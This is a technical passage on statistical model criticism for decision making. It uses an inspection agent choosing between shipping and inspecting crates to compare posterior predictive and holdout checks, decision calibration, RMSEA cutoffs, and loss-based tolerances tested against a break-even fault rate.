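Suppose the inspection agent has corrected its fault rate for group A to 0.008 but still assumes that faults occur independently. The units come in crates of 250, so they average two faults per crate. The agent models the number of faults in a crate with a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for independent rare events. In reality, faults cluster because a worn tool spoils several units in a row. The average is still 2, but the variance between crates is 4, twice the variance the Poisson model implies.

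The agent has records of 400 crates with 800 faults in total, and 25 of the crates contain six or more. It fits the model to these records and runs two posterior predictive checks.

| Test quantity | Real data | Mean of replicated values | Standard deviation of replicated values | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average faults per crate | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Crates with six or more faults | 25 | 6.7 | 2.8 | below 0.0001 |

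The model passes the first check and clearly fails the second. Whether the failure matters depends on the losses. If each shipped fault costs 100 wherever it occurs, shipping a crate costs 200 on average and inspecting it costs 500, and clustering changes neither figure. But suppose the customer also charges 10,000 for any crate with six or more faults. The model puts the probability of such a crate at 1.7%, so it predicts an average shipping cost of 366, which is still less than the cost of inspection. The real frequency is 6.25%, so shipping costs 825 on average and the agent should inspect. With this extra charge, the agent needs a test quantity that responds to the upper tail of the fault counts.

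### Using the same data twice

The value of 0.5 for the average is weak evidence that the model fits. The agent chose the model's rate to match the average of these 400 crates, so a value near 0.5 was almost inevitable. A posterior predictive check is too lenient because it uses the same data to fit the model and to judge it.

Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, fit a normal distribution with known variance and unknown mean, and use the sample average as the test quantity. The replicated averages centre on the posterior mean, which is a weighted average of the sample average and the prior mean. As the number of observations n grows, the weight on the prior mean shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and so does the gap between the sample average and the posterior mean. The spread of the replicated averages shrinks more slowly, in proportion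 to 1/√n, so the gap becomes negligible relative to the spread and the p-value approaches 0.5. This happens even if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

Two earlier proposals adjust the p-values so that they are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when the model is correct. This makes a single p-value easier to interpret, but Moran and colleagues show that it doesn't necessarily help find errors. In their example, the adjusted p-values have the same distribution whether the data are normal or Cauchy.

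A better remedy is to fit the model on one part of the records and compute the test quantity on the rest. The agent draws parameters from the posterior for the first part, simulates as many observations as the second part contains, and compares the test quantity in the simulated data with its value in the second part. Moran and colleagues call this a holdout predictive check. Li and Huggins (2022) developed the same procedure independently in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*. Both papers prove that, in large samples, the check at the 5% level rejects a correct model about 5% of the time, provided the test quantity is approximately normally distributed.

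A holdout check can reject a wrong model much more often than a posterior predictive check. In one simulation, Moran and colleagues fitted a linear model with two hidden factors to 1,000 observations of six measurements, two of which depended on the factors through a square or a sine. The posterior predictive check rejected this wrong model in 12.6% of trials and the holdout check in 63.2%.

They also fitted a model that sorts words into topics to 100,000 *New York Times* articles. With 1,000 topics for a vocabulary of 5,000 words, the model had largely memorised the articles, yet the posterior predictive p-value stayed close to 0.5. The holdout check began to reject the model beyond about 200 topics, but it did not reject models with very few topics. Moran and colleagues had seen the same in other work. They explain that a model that is too simple can compensate with vague predictions, so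 that little in the real data looks surprising.

Li and Huggins found in simulations that the power of the posterior predictive check depended heavily on the test quantity. They fitted a Poisson model to counts with an average of 2 and a variance about 200 times as large as the model allows. With the average as the test quantity, the posterior predictive check had almost no power even at 5,000 observations, while the split check rejected the model about 90% of the time. With the average of the squares or cubes, the power of both checks approached one. So an analyst who picks a quantity that the fit doesn't automatically match can find a serious error without splitting the data.

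The split check detected the error through the average only because the counts varied so much that the held-out average differed from the fitted one by more than the model allowed for. In the crate example, the variance is only twice what the model predicts, and by Li and Huggins's formula a split check on the average has a power of about 17%, however many crates the agent has recorded. The power is even lower if the counts vary less than the model predicts.

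Li and Huggins propose catching such errors by dividing the data into many parts, running a split check in each, and testing whether the resulting p-values are evenly spread. As the amount of data grows, the power of this divided check approaches one for nearly any error that changes the distribution of the p-values. But an agent that wants to ignore harmless errors may prefer the single split. Li and Huggins note that its weak response to small deviations can be an advantage, since such deviations are almost inevitable.

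The agent should split the records according to how it will use the model. If it will make decisions about future units, it should fit the model on earlier records and hold out the latest ones. If it will deal with new suppliers, it should hold out whole suppliers instead of a few units from each. Li and Huggins recommend holding out about half the data in most cases.

Splitting the data has drawbacks, as Moran and colleagues acknowledge. The check uses fewer observations, and its result depends on which records fall in which part. It also can't use a quantity that requires all the observations together.

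A held-out check is still a fit test. The choice of test quantity limits which kinds of error can cause a rejection, but not how small those errors can be.

### Checks that need no chosen quantity

Some recent methods aim to show where a model fails when the analyst has no particular error in mind. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (Covington and Miller, 2025) rewrites a model so that each parameter and data point corresponds to a number that would be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the model were right. The analyst can then test any subset of these numbers for uneven spread or dependence to trace a failure to one part of the model.

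*Model Criticism via Stochastic Optimization* (2026) addresses models that an analyst can simulate but whose likelihood is unavailable. The method fits the model to one part of the data, then uses the held-out part to reweight the fitted model's simulated outcomes. Large changes in weight show where the model fails, and a Pearson chi-squared test on the outcome frequencies shows whether the changes could be due to chance.

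These methods could reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for, such as the clustering in the crates. But they don't account for the losses, so the agent would still have to work out whether the problem affects its decision.

### Realised loss minus predicted loss

The agent can also build its test quantity from the loss function. For each past case i, it takes the loss L that its action aᵢ incurred given the outcome yᵢ and subtracts the loss that the model predicted for that action. The loss gap is the average over n cases:

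G = (1/n) · Σ [L(aᵢ, yᵢ) − E_model L(aᵢ, Y)]

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) uses the phrase "no surprises" for the property that the expected loss equals the predicted one.

In the crate example with the charge of 10,000, the model predicts a loss of 366 per shipped crate and the realised loss is 825, so the gap is 459. Over 400 crates, that gap is nearly seven times the standard error the model implies. Without the charge, both losses are 200 and the gap is zero. The same model and records therefore produce a strong signal only when clustering is costly. The loss function already gave weight to the tail, so the agent didn't have to decide beforehand that the tail mattered.

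However, a loss gap can occur without regret. With the original fault rates and no charge for crates, both groups have a gap, but shipping is the wrong decision only in B. Conversely, if the model put the fault rate in A at 0.03, the agent would inspect every unit at exactly the expected cost of 2 per unit. The gap would be zero, even though shipping would have saved 1.20 per unit.

Measuring the gap can also take a lot of data when large losses are rare. In group B the loss from a shipped unit has a standard deviation of 15. With 1,000 units the standard error of the average loss is 0.47, almost as large as the gap of 0.50, and with 10,000 units it is 0.15.

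### Calibration near the break-even rate

Many models give each case its own probability instead of one rate per group. If such a model is well calibrated at every level of probability, someone who acts on its predictions can correctly anticipate the resulting loss under any loss function.

Calibration is hard to check in full when there are many possible outcomes, because the analyst has to group cases with similar predicted distributions. According to *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), this is impractical beyond a few dimensions. The most common measure, the expected calibration error, therefore uses only the probability of the most likely outcome. For the inspection agent, that outcome is always a sound unit, with a predicted probability of 0.995 in A and 0.982 in B. If the agent sorts predictions into ten bins of equal width, as is common, both groups fall into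 the same bin. With equally large groups, the measured error is 0.004, which does not show that the fault rate in B is on the wrong side of 0.02.

An agent that knows its losses can concentrate on the predictions that affect its choice. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, point out that calibration is unnecessary where one action has a lower loss under every outcome, and essential where the loss curves of two actions cross. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) gives a mathematical version for financial trades. If the objective is curved enough, the error in the chosen trade is at most proportional to the miscalibration in the part of the forecast that affects the objective.

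For the inspection agent, this suggests comparing predicted and observed fault rates among units with predictions just below the break-even rate of 0.02. There may be few such units. Suppose 4,000 of the agent's 100,000 units have predictions between 0.015 and 0.020, with an average of 0.0175. The standard error of their observed fault rate is then about 0.002, and their average prediction is only 0.0025 below the break-even rate. The agent would need several times as many records to tell reliably whether their true fault rate is above or below 0.02.

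A narrow band also misses serious errors outside it. Units with a predicted rate of 0.005 and a true rate of 0.05 are far from the band, but shipping them costs 5 per unit, while inspecting them costs 2. The agent can cover these units by grouping units by the action the model recommends, so that the check includes every unit the agent would ship, whatever its predicted rate.

### Decision calibration

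Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, turned this idea into a formal requirement. Let p̂(X) be the predicted probabilities for a case with features X, Y the real outcome, and Ŷ an outcome drawn at random from the predicted probabilities. A decision rule δ turns a prediction into an action, and ℓ is a loss function. The predictions are decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if

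E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))]

for every loss function in the set and every rule that would be the best response to the predictions under some loss function in the set. The left side is the loss that the model predicts for a rule, and the right side is the loss that the rule really incurs.

Because the requirement also covers rules the agent doesn't follow, it guarantees that no rule in the set is better than the agent's own. Under the model, the agent's rule has a predicted loss no higher than any other rule's. If all the predicted losses equal the real ones, its real loss is no higher either. Like value equivalence, this guarantee depends on accurate predictions for the rules the agent doesn't follow.

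The inspection example shows what goes wrong without this. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the set includes fault costs from 100 to 150. At a fault cost of 150, the break-even rate falls to 0.013, and the best response to the predictions is to ship A and inspect B. The table gives the losses of three rules at the agent's actual fault cost of 100.

| Rule | Predicted loss per unit | Real loss per unit |
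|---|---|---|
| Ship both groups | 1.15 | 1.55 |
| Ship A, inspect B | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| Inspect both groups | 2.00 | 2.00 |

An agent that looked only at its current rule would find that shipping costs 1.55 instead of 1.15, which is still less than 2, so it might keep shipping everything. If it also compared the losses under the second rule, it would find that inspecting B would save 0.15 per unit overall, or 0.30 per unit of B.

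Zhao and colleagues prove that full calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for all loss functions and all numbers of actions. The number of cases needed to verify full calibration grows with the number of distinct predictions, which can itself grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Decision calibration is much easier to verify when the number of actions is limited. With K actions, each decision rule divides the predictions into at most K regions, and verification only requires comparing average predictions with average outcomes in each region. The number of cases needed to verify approximate decision calibration then grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes.

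Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on a data set of skin lesions in seven diagnostic categories, using an image classifier with an accuracy of about 90%. In their motivating example, a hospital uses the predicted probabilities to decide whether to treat a patient. The hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the loss the classifier predicted. After they adjusted the predictions to reduce the worst violations of decision calibration, the two losses almost matched.

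They also generated 500 random loss functions with three actions each. About five rounds of adjustment were enough to reduce both the average and the largest gap between predicted and true loss. But the decisions improved only slightly, and the classifier's accuracy rose by 0.40%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method corrects predicted losses than that it leads to better treatment. Random loss functions are also a poor guide to the losses real hospitals face.

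A trivial model can be decision calibrated. If the inspection agent's model gave every unit the overall fault rate of 0.0155, it would predict the loss of every available rule correctly. The agent would ship everything at a cost of 1.55 per unit without learning that inspecting B would reduce this to 1.40, because the model's predictions don't distinguish B from A. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) makes the same point with a rain forecast that always gives the long-run frequency of rain. The guarantee also applies only to averages over many cases, so a hospital can't use it to assure a particular patient that a treatment's expected loss is low.

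Raeth and Ludwig therefore report the realised cost alongside the gap between expected and realised cost. They compared a conventional European weather model with a machine-learning model on three tasks: protecting crops from frost, protecting people from heat and deciding how much wind power to promise in advance. In one version of the frost task, failing to protect crops that then freeze costs 7 and protecting them unnecessarily costs 3. If we ignore temperatures between these two cases, protection is worthwhile when the probability of a killing frost exceeds 30%, which serves as the break-even rate.

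They found that performance on standard forecast measures did not reliably carry over to decisions, and that the ranking of the two models could change even between similar tasks. An agent therefore can't rely on a general accuracy score to choose a model for a specific task. They found no published cost functions for such decisions and had to invent plausible ones, so the results don't show which model a real farmer should use. Raeth and Ludwig add that every general accuracy score that rewards honest probabilities corresponds to some cost function, which may not be the user's own.

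The number of loss functions to include depends on who will use the predictions. A company that sells forecasts to many customers needs a guarantee that covers all of them. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) distinguishes between the payoff a user loses by trusting a miscalibrated predictor in one fixed task and the largest such loss over all tasks with bounded payoffs. The inspection agent's regret is the first kind of loss, calculated for its own task. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) looks for measures that limit the harm to any decision maker and that analysts can still estimate from a small sample. An agent with known, stable losses doesn't need such broad protection and can use its data on the one task it faces.

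### What each quantity detects and requires

| Test quantity | Detects | Ignores | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average or tail count on the fitting data | Features that the fitted model can't reproduce | Overfitting, and features that the fit matches automatically | One batch of records |
| Average or tail count on held-out data | Overfitting as well, and changes over time if the held-out records are later | Most errors that leave the chosen feature unchanged | Enough records to split, and enough rare events to count for a tail |
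| Realised minus predicted loss | Actions that cost more or less than predicted | Cheaper actions not taken, and errors that cancel out across groups | Outcomes of the actions taken |
| Calibration near the break-even rate | Wrong probabilities where a small error can change the choice | Large errors in predictions far from the break-even rate | Many cases in a narrow band |
| Decision calibration | Wrong predicted losses for the agent's rule and its alternatives | Better rules that use information missing from the predictions | Outcomes that reveal the loss of every action |

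The last requirement is easy to meet in the inspection example. Whether a unit is faulty doesn't depend on what the agent does with it, so each record shows the cost of both shipping and inspecting. The agent can use the cost of shipping minus the cost of inspecting as its test quantity and average it separately for each group. With 10,000 records per group, the expected average is 0.30 in B (standard error 0.15) and −1.20 in A (standard error 0.09). A positive average means shipping is the wrong choice. The average in A is negative, so the model's error about A no longer counts against it, however many records are added.

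## Setting the tolerance from the stakes

A test quantity measures how far the model is from reality, but the agent still has to decide how large an error to accept. That limit is its tolerance, and a check raises an alarm when the measured error exceeds it. An analyst can base the tolerance on a convention in the field, on the point at which a larger model would give better estimates, or on the losses an error would cause. In the inspection example, these approaches give very different limits.

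### Conventional cut-offs for close fit

Social scientists have used conventional limits for decades. They often work with structural equation models, in which a few hidden factors, such as self-esteem, explain people's answers to many questions. Each model implies a pattern of covariances between the answers, and a chi-squared test compares this pattern with the observed one. Because the models are approximations, the test rejects most of them in large samples.

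The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) estimates the size of the misfit instead:

RMSEA = √( max(χ² − df, 0) / (df · (N − 1)) )

Here χ² is the test statistic, N is the number of respondents and df is the degrees of freedom, which fall as the model gains parameters. If the model is exactly right, χ² equals df on average, so subtracting df removes the part due to chance. If the model is wrong, the remainder grows in proportion to N, so dividing by N − 1 cancels this growth. Dividing by df penalises models that fit well only because they have many parameters.

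For example, a model with 10 degrees of freedom, 201 respondents and a χ² of 20 has an RMSEA of √(10 / (10 × 200)) = 0.071. With 2,001 respondents and the same misfit, χ² would be about 110 and the RMSEA would still be √(100 / (10 × 2,000)) = 0.071. The p-value of the chi-squared test would fall from 0.03 to practically zero.

According to *Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (2019), researchers regard an RMSEA of up to 0.05 as very good, up to 0.08 as good, up to 0.10 as mediocre and anything higher as unacceptable. Another popular limit, 0.06, comes from Hu and Bentler's 1999 simulation study. *Polish adaptation of multisource assessment of children's social competence* requires a value below 0.08 and treats values close to 0.06 as best.

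Researchers can also run a test of close fit. Its null hypothesis is that the true RMSEA is at most 0.05, so it rejects the model only if the data indicate a larger misfit. *Towards Valid and Reliable Privacy Concern Scales* (2023) applied it to a questionnaire about internet privacy. The ten-question and eight-question versions both failed the chi-squared test of exact fit in two samples. The ten-question version also failed the test of close fit, but the eight-question version passed it, with p-values of 0.086 and 0.394.

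Passing this test does not show that the fit is close, because a small sample may contain too little evidence to reject the hypothesis. *Validity and Reliability of the Scale Internet Users' Information Privacy Concern (IUIPC)* (2020) also describes a test of not-close fit, whose null hypothesis is that the RMSEA is at least 0.05. Rejecting that hypothesis supports the model.

Both tests depend on the limit of 0.05, but good evidence argues against using one limit everywhere. *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices* (Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner, 2023) points out that Hu and Bentler simulated models with three factors and five questions per factor. The errors they introduced were missing links between factors, or between a question and a second factor. A model with only one factor can't contain either error, yet researchers apply the same limits to it. *AI Cartography*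 (2026), which uses the RMSEA to study AI benchmark scores, adds that the traditional limits come from samples of 200 to 500 cases with fewer than 30 variables.

The RMSEA also depends on features of a study unrelated to whether the model is right. In earlier simulations that Groskurth and colleagues review, a misspecified model generally had a higher RMSEA when the questions measured their factor more precisely, so a model could appear to fit worse because the questionnaire was better. Adding questions lowered the RMSEA, as did some estimation methods.

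Groskurth and colleagues recommend using simulation to set limits for each study. In *The simulation-cum-ROC approach*, the RMSEA limit for a one-factor model of five self-esteem questions was 0.097. The model's RMSEA of 0.074 was therefore acceptable, although it would have failed at a limit of 0.06.

However, tailoring can bring back the original problem. *Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA* sets each limit at the RMSEA that only 5% of samples would exceed if the model were exactly right. For a given model and sample size, the RMSEA rises with χ², so this limit amounts to a fit test at the 5% level. The limit shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so the RMSEA of every approximate model eventually exceeds it.

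For a single fault rate, the chi-squared statistic is z² with one degree of freedom, and in a long record the RMSEA is approximately the model's error divided by s₀. This gives 0.043 for group A and 0.038 for group B. Both would count as very good fits, even though shipping B has a regret of 0.30 per unit. A limit of 0.05 allows an error of 0.0035 in A, where 0.015 would be harmless, and 0.0066 in B, where 0.002 is enough to change the decision. The cut-offs weren't designed for fault rates, but a limit on the RMSEA would have this weakness in any application, because the formula doesn't include the losses.

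### When a larger model would estimate better

Even when a simple model is wrong, it can give better estimates than a larger one. The larger model has to estimate extra parameters from the same data, which makes its results noisier. Hjort's early-1990s report *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* calculates how wrong the simple model can be before the larger one becomes more accurate.

Suppose an engineer wants to estimate the median lifetime of a component. The narrow model is the exponential distribution, which assumes the risk of failure does not change with age. The wide model is the Weibull distribution, which adds a shape parameter γ that lets the risk rise or fall with age. The two are identical when γ = 1. If the true γ is 1.05, the exponential model gives a slightly biased estimate of the median. The Weibull model avoids this bias, but any error in its estimate of γ carries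 over to its estimate of the median.

Hjort compares the models by their mean squared error, which is the variance of an estimate plus the square of its bias. Let γ₀ be the value at which the wide model reduces to the narrow one, and let n be the number of observations. Write κ/√n for the standard error of the estimated γ when the narrow model is true, and b for the change in the final estimate per unit of error in γ, once the other parameters have adjusted. In large samples and for small errors, the mean squared errors are approximately

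Narrow model: V + b²(γ − γ₀)²

Wide model: V + b²κ²/n

where V is the variance that both estimates share. The narrow model is therefore at least as accurate whenever

|γ − γ₀| ≤ κ/√n

The limit does not depend on b, so it is the same whether the engineer estimates the median, the mean or the share of components that last ten years. The narrow model fixes γ at γ₀, which causes an error of γ − γ₀. The wide model estimates γ, with a typical sampling error of κ/√n. Both errors affect the final estimate through the same factor b, so b can't change which is larger. If b is zero, the models are equally accurate.

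For the Weibull distribution, κ is 0.779, so the exponential model can tolerate an error in γ of 0.078 with 100 observations and 0.0078 with 10,000. Hjort gives a similar result for data from a *t* distribution, where the normal model gives more accurate estimates as long as the degrees of freedom are at least 1.458√n. For the *t* distribution with 50 degrees of freedom in Estima's example, the normal model should be more accurate up to about 1,200 observations.

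A test of the narrow model at the 5% level has only 17% power to detect an error at the edge of this range, and it needs almost four times as many observations to reach 50%. An engineer who waits for the test to reject will often switch to the wide model too late. Switching when the estimated γ is more than one standard error from γ₀, which corresponds to a significance level of about 32%, would fit the criterion better.

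Hjort also shows that the engineer can avoid a sharp switch by averaging the two estimates. If z is the distance of the estimated γ from γ₀ in standard errors, the wide model gets a weight of z²/(1 + z²) and the narrow model gets the rest. The part of the mean squared error that comes from γ is then at worst 25% larger than with the wide model alone.

The criterion is this simple only for one extra parameter and squared error. With several extra parameters, a model may be good enough for estimating one quantity but not another, because errors in some directions may leave the first quantity unchanged. If the engineer minimises average absolute error instead of squared error, the limit falls to between 0.80 and 1.00 times κ/√n, depending on the quantity.

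A more accurate estimate can have a misleading margin of error. Whenever the narrow model's estimate is biased, its 90% confidence intervals contain the true value less than 90% of the time. Hjort suggests keeping the narrow estimate where it is more accurate but calculating the interval with the wide model or a method that assumes no particular distribution.

The inspection agent can treat its fixed fault rate as the narrow model and a rate estimated from its records as the wide one. Here κ equals s₀. With 100 records per group, the limits are about 0.007 for A and 0.013 for B, so both errors are acceptable, including the harmful one in B. With 10,000 records, the limits fall to 0.0007 and 0.0013, and both errors exceed them, including the harmless one in A. The agent can use this criterion to decide when to replace a fixed rate with an estimate, but using it as an alarm limit would eventually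 lead the agent to reject every approximate model as records accumulate.

### Margins from the losses

The losses give a limit that does not depend on the amount of data. Let h be the extra cost of inspecting a sound unit instead of shipping it, and g the saving from inspecting a faulty one. The break-even rate is

p* = h / (h + g)

In the inspection example, h is 2 and g is 98, so p* is 0.02. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) gives the same formula for medical treatment and traces it to Pauker and Kassirer (1975). There, h is the harm of treating a healthy patient and g is the benefit of treating a sick one.

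The tolerance is 0.015 in A and 0.002 in B, which is the difference between the model's rate and the break-even rate in each case. The tolerance applies only when the true rate is higher than the model's, since a lower rate can't make shipping the wrong choice.

| Source of the tolerance | Largest error in A | Largest error in B | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA of 0.05 | 0.0035 | 0.0066 | Neither |
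| Hjort's criterion, 100 records | 0.0071 | 0.0133 | Neither |
| Hjort's criterion, 10,000 records | 0.0007 | 0.0013 | Both |
| Losses | 0.0150 | 0.0020 | B only |

The last column assumes the agent knows the true errors, 0.003 in A and 0.005 in B. In practice the agent has to estimate them, so it also needs a test that allows for sampling noise around the limit.

An alarm at the break-even rate itself may be too strict, because just above that rate shipping costs only slightly more than inspecting. The regret of shipping there is

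(h + g) · (p − p*) = 100 · (p − 0.02)

An agent that accepts a regret of r per unit can therefore raise its limit by r/(h + g). If it accepts a regret of 0.1 per unit, the limit rises from 0.02 to 0.021, and the tolerances become 0.016 in A and 0.003 in B. The true rate in B is 0.023, which is above the new limit, so the agent would still raise an alarm there.

The accepted regret per unit should depend on how many units the decision covers. For 10,000 units, a regret of 0.1 per unit adds up to 1,000. If the company wants to lose no more than 200 on those units, the agent can accept only 0.02 per unit, and the limit becomes 0.0202.

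When the stakes change, the tolerances change, even if the model and the data stay the same. If a shipped fault costs 300 instead of 100, the break-even rate falls to 2/300 = 0.0067, and the tolerance in A shrinks from 0.015 to 0.0017. The model's error of 0.003 now exceeds this tolerance. Shipping a unit from A costs 300 × 0.008 = 2.40 on average and inspecting it costs 2, so the regret is 0.40 per unit.

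In B, the higher cost has the opposite effect. The model's rate of 0.018 is now well above the break-even rate, so the agent inspects the group, which is also the right choice at the true rate of 0.023. That choice would be wrong only if the true rate were below 0.0067. A check designed for a fault cost of 100 would flag B, where the decision is right, and miss the costly error in A.

### Misspecified predictions and decision thresholds

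A model that covers many groups can be wrong by a different amount in each. If the analyst fits it to all the data together, improving the prediction for one group may worsen the prediction for another. Dominitz and Manski study the consequences in what they call the prediction-threshold problem, in which a clinician must choose both a model to predict each patient's probability of illness and a threshold above which to treat.

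On this welfare scale, a healthy untreated patient scores 1 and a sick untreated patient scores 0. A treated patient scores U whether healthy or sick, so treatment is the better choice when the probability of illness exceeds 1 − U. If U is 0.5, the break-even probability is also 0.5.

In Dominitz and Manski's main computation, patients fall into four equally common groups, numbered 0 to 3. The probability of illness in each group can take any of 21 values from 0 to 1, which gives 194,481 combinations. For each combination, they worked out what a model would predict with unlimited data, applied the threshold and calculated the average regret per patient. The table shows the largest regret for each model when U and the threshold are both 0.5.

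| Model | Any combination possible | Risk never falls from one group to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Straight line fitted to the four groups | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Logistic curve fitted to the four groups | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Yes-or-no classifier | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Separate rate for each group | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without any data, the maximum regret would be 0.50. The straight line and the logistic curve perform poorly when the risk can jump up and down between groups, because neither can follow those jumps. When the risk can only rise or stay level, both are still misspecified, but they rarely put a group far on the wrong side of the threshold. Whether a misspecified model is good enough therefore depends on which states of the world the clinician can rule out.

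More data would not solve the problem. With only 40 patients, the maximum regret in the second column was 0.06 for the line and 0.04 for the curve, slightly less than with unlimited data. Dominitz and Manski explain that when a model's prediction is on the wrong side of the threshold, sampling noise sometimes moves it to the correct side.

Changing the threshold can sometimes compensate for a poor model. Suppose the clinician knows only the overall rate of illness and that risk never falls from one group to the next, from group 0 to group 3. Using a threshold of 0.5 for everyone gives a maximum regret of 0.25, but using thresholds of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the four groups reduces it to 0.08. The clinician then treats the lowest-risk group only when illness is very common overall, and the highest-risk group even when it is fairly rare.

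A correct model can also lead to poor decisions if the threshold is poorly chosen. In another version, treatment scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 in the four groups, so the right thresholds are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If the clinician must use a single threshold for everyone and any combination of risks is possible, even the correct model has a maximum regret of 0.28. Ignoring the data and choosing the better treatment for each group from the scores alone would limit it to 0.20.

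Single thresholds are common in medicine. American guidelines recommend some form of preventive treatment when a woman's predicted risk of breast cancer over the next five years is above 1.7%. Dominitz and Manski found no explanation of why the threshold should be the same for all women, even though age and other illnesses could affect the harm from a wrong decision.

All these figures are worst cases, so they do not predict what an actual clinic would lose. But they show that a tolerance calculated for one threshold may not be valid for another, and that a model serving several groups needs a separate tolerance for each group whose stakes differ.

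### Losses known only within a range

The agent may not know exactly what a fault costs. Dominitz and Manski note that treatment is right in their problem when the probability of illness plus U exceeds 1. Overestimating U by 0.05 therefore affects the choice in the same way as overestimating the probability by 0.05. In the inspection example, the agent multiplies the cost of a fault by the fault rate and compares the result with the cost of inspection, so a 10% error in the cost of a fault matters as much as a 10% error in the rate.

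An analyst can estimate losses from data, as health economists do when they ask people to choose between hypothetical states of health and derive scores from the answers. If the agent knows only a range for a loss, it can calculate the tolerance at the end least favourable to its current action. Suppose a shipped fault costs between 80 and 150. The break-even rate is then between 2/150 = 0.0133 and 2/80 = 0.025. For A, the agent should use 0.0133, which gives a tolerance of 0.0083. The model's error of 0.003 is smaller than this, so shipping A is right at every cost in the range.

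In B, the model's rate of 0.018 lies between the two break-even rates. Even if the model were exactly right, shipping would be better if a fault cost 80 and inspection would be better if it cost 150, so no tolerance for model error can settle the choice. The agent would gain more from learning the cost of a fault than from checking the model again.

If the agent can't narrow the range, it can minimise its maximum regret. At a fault rate of 0.018, the maximum regret per unit is 150 × 0.018 − 2 = 0.70 for shipping and 2 − 80 × 0.018 = 0.56 for inspecting, so the agent should inspect B. This rule is equivalent to comparing the costs of shipping and inspecting at the midpoint of the range, which is 115 here. Dominitz and Manski describe a similar midpoint rule for cases where the losses are known and the probability lies within a range.

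With both uncertain, the agent can combine the ranges. If the fault rate in B is between 0.016 and 0.026, the average cost of shipping a unit is between 80 × 0.016 = 1.28 and 150 × 0.026 = 3.90. The maximum regret is 1.90 for shipping and 0.72 for inspection, which makes the case for inspection much stronger.

These calculations assume that the agent must treat every unit in the group alike. Dominitz and Manski point out that when either of two actions could turn out to be better, dividing the group between them gives a lower maximum regret. At a fault rate of 0.018, the agent could inspect a random 56% of the units from B and ship the rest. Its maximum regret would then be about 0.31 per unit, instead of 0.56 for inspecting them all.

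## Testing whether an error exceeds the tolerance

An agent needs a test that allows for both its tolerance and sampling noise, because part of the error in its records is noise. For example, in a record of 1,000 units from a group with a true fault rate of 0.02, the observed rate will usually fall between 0.011 and 0.029.

In *Testing the Approximate Validity of Statistical Hypotheses*, Hodges and Lehmann (1954) proposed testing whether a model is close enough to the truth for practical purposes, rather than exactly right. They distinguished statistical significance, where chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference, from material significance, where the difference is large enough to matter. The analyst defines the set of distributions that are close enough to the model, then tests whether the true distribution is in that set. Hodges and Lehmann adapted several standard tests to do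 this, including the chi-squared test and Student's test for comparing two averages. Their version of Student's test tests whether the averages differ by more than a stated amount.

The analyst has to choose a measure of distance and a limit on it. An encyclopedia article, *Goodness of Fit*, gives the example of a limit of 0.07 on the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the model and the truth. The ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the same measure without a limit. At the 5% level, it rejects the model when the observed gap exceeds about 1.36/√n, which is 0.136 for 100 observations and 0.014 for 10,000. With the limit, the rejection threshold stays above 0.07 however many observations there are.

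The chance of rejection varies among the distributions within the limit. To keep the significance level at 5%, the analyst sets the threshold so that no distribution within the limit leads to rejection more than 5% of the time.

Hodges and Lehmann gave little guidance on choosing the limit. Lindsay and Liu quote their remark that this choice raises problems similar to those of choosing the alternative against which a test should have a given power, and they find the remark hard to apply. In separate work, Liu and Lindsay defined closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but they still struggled to find a set of distributions with a simple interpretation. The inspection agent avoids this problem because its limit of 0.02 comes from the losses.

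### Testing the two fault rates against the limit

For each group, the agent tests the hypothesis that the true fault rate is at most 0.02. The z-score now measures the distance from the limit instead of the distance from the model's rate:

z = (p̂ − 0.02) / √(0.02 × 0.98 / n)

Shipping would be the wrong choice only if the rate were above the limit, so the agent uses a one-sided test and raises an alarm when z exceeds 1.645. The probability of a false alarm is highest, at 5%, when the rate is exactly 0.02.

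Suppose again that the observed rates equal the true ones. With 100,000 units per group, the standard error is 0.00044. The score is −0.012/0.00044 = −27.1 for group A and 0.003/0.00044 = 6.8 for group B, so only group B raises an alarm.

| Recorded units per group | z, group A | z, group B | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.86 | 0.21 | None |
| 1,000 | −2.7 | 0.68 | None |
| 10,000 | −8.6 | 2.1 | B |
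| 100,000 | −27.1 | 6.8 | B |

In the ordinary fit test, more data made both groups more likely to fail. In this test, more data makes an alarm less likely for group A, because A's true rate is below the limit.

The agent could get the same result by keeping the fit test's scores, 13.45 for A and 11.89 for B, and changing the thresholds. Each threshold would be the tolerance divided by the standard error, plus an allowance for noise. With 100,000 units, the thresholds are 70.5 for A and 6.5 for B. They grow roughly in proportion to √n, as the scores do, so the score for a tolerable error stays below its threshold as the sample grows. Estima's threshold eventually failed because it rose only with the logarithm of the sample size.

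### The burden of proof

So far the agent has followed an alarm rule, assuming that its model is adequate until the data show an excessive error. It could instead follow a clearance rule, assuming that the model is inadequate until the data show that any error is within the tolerance.

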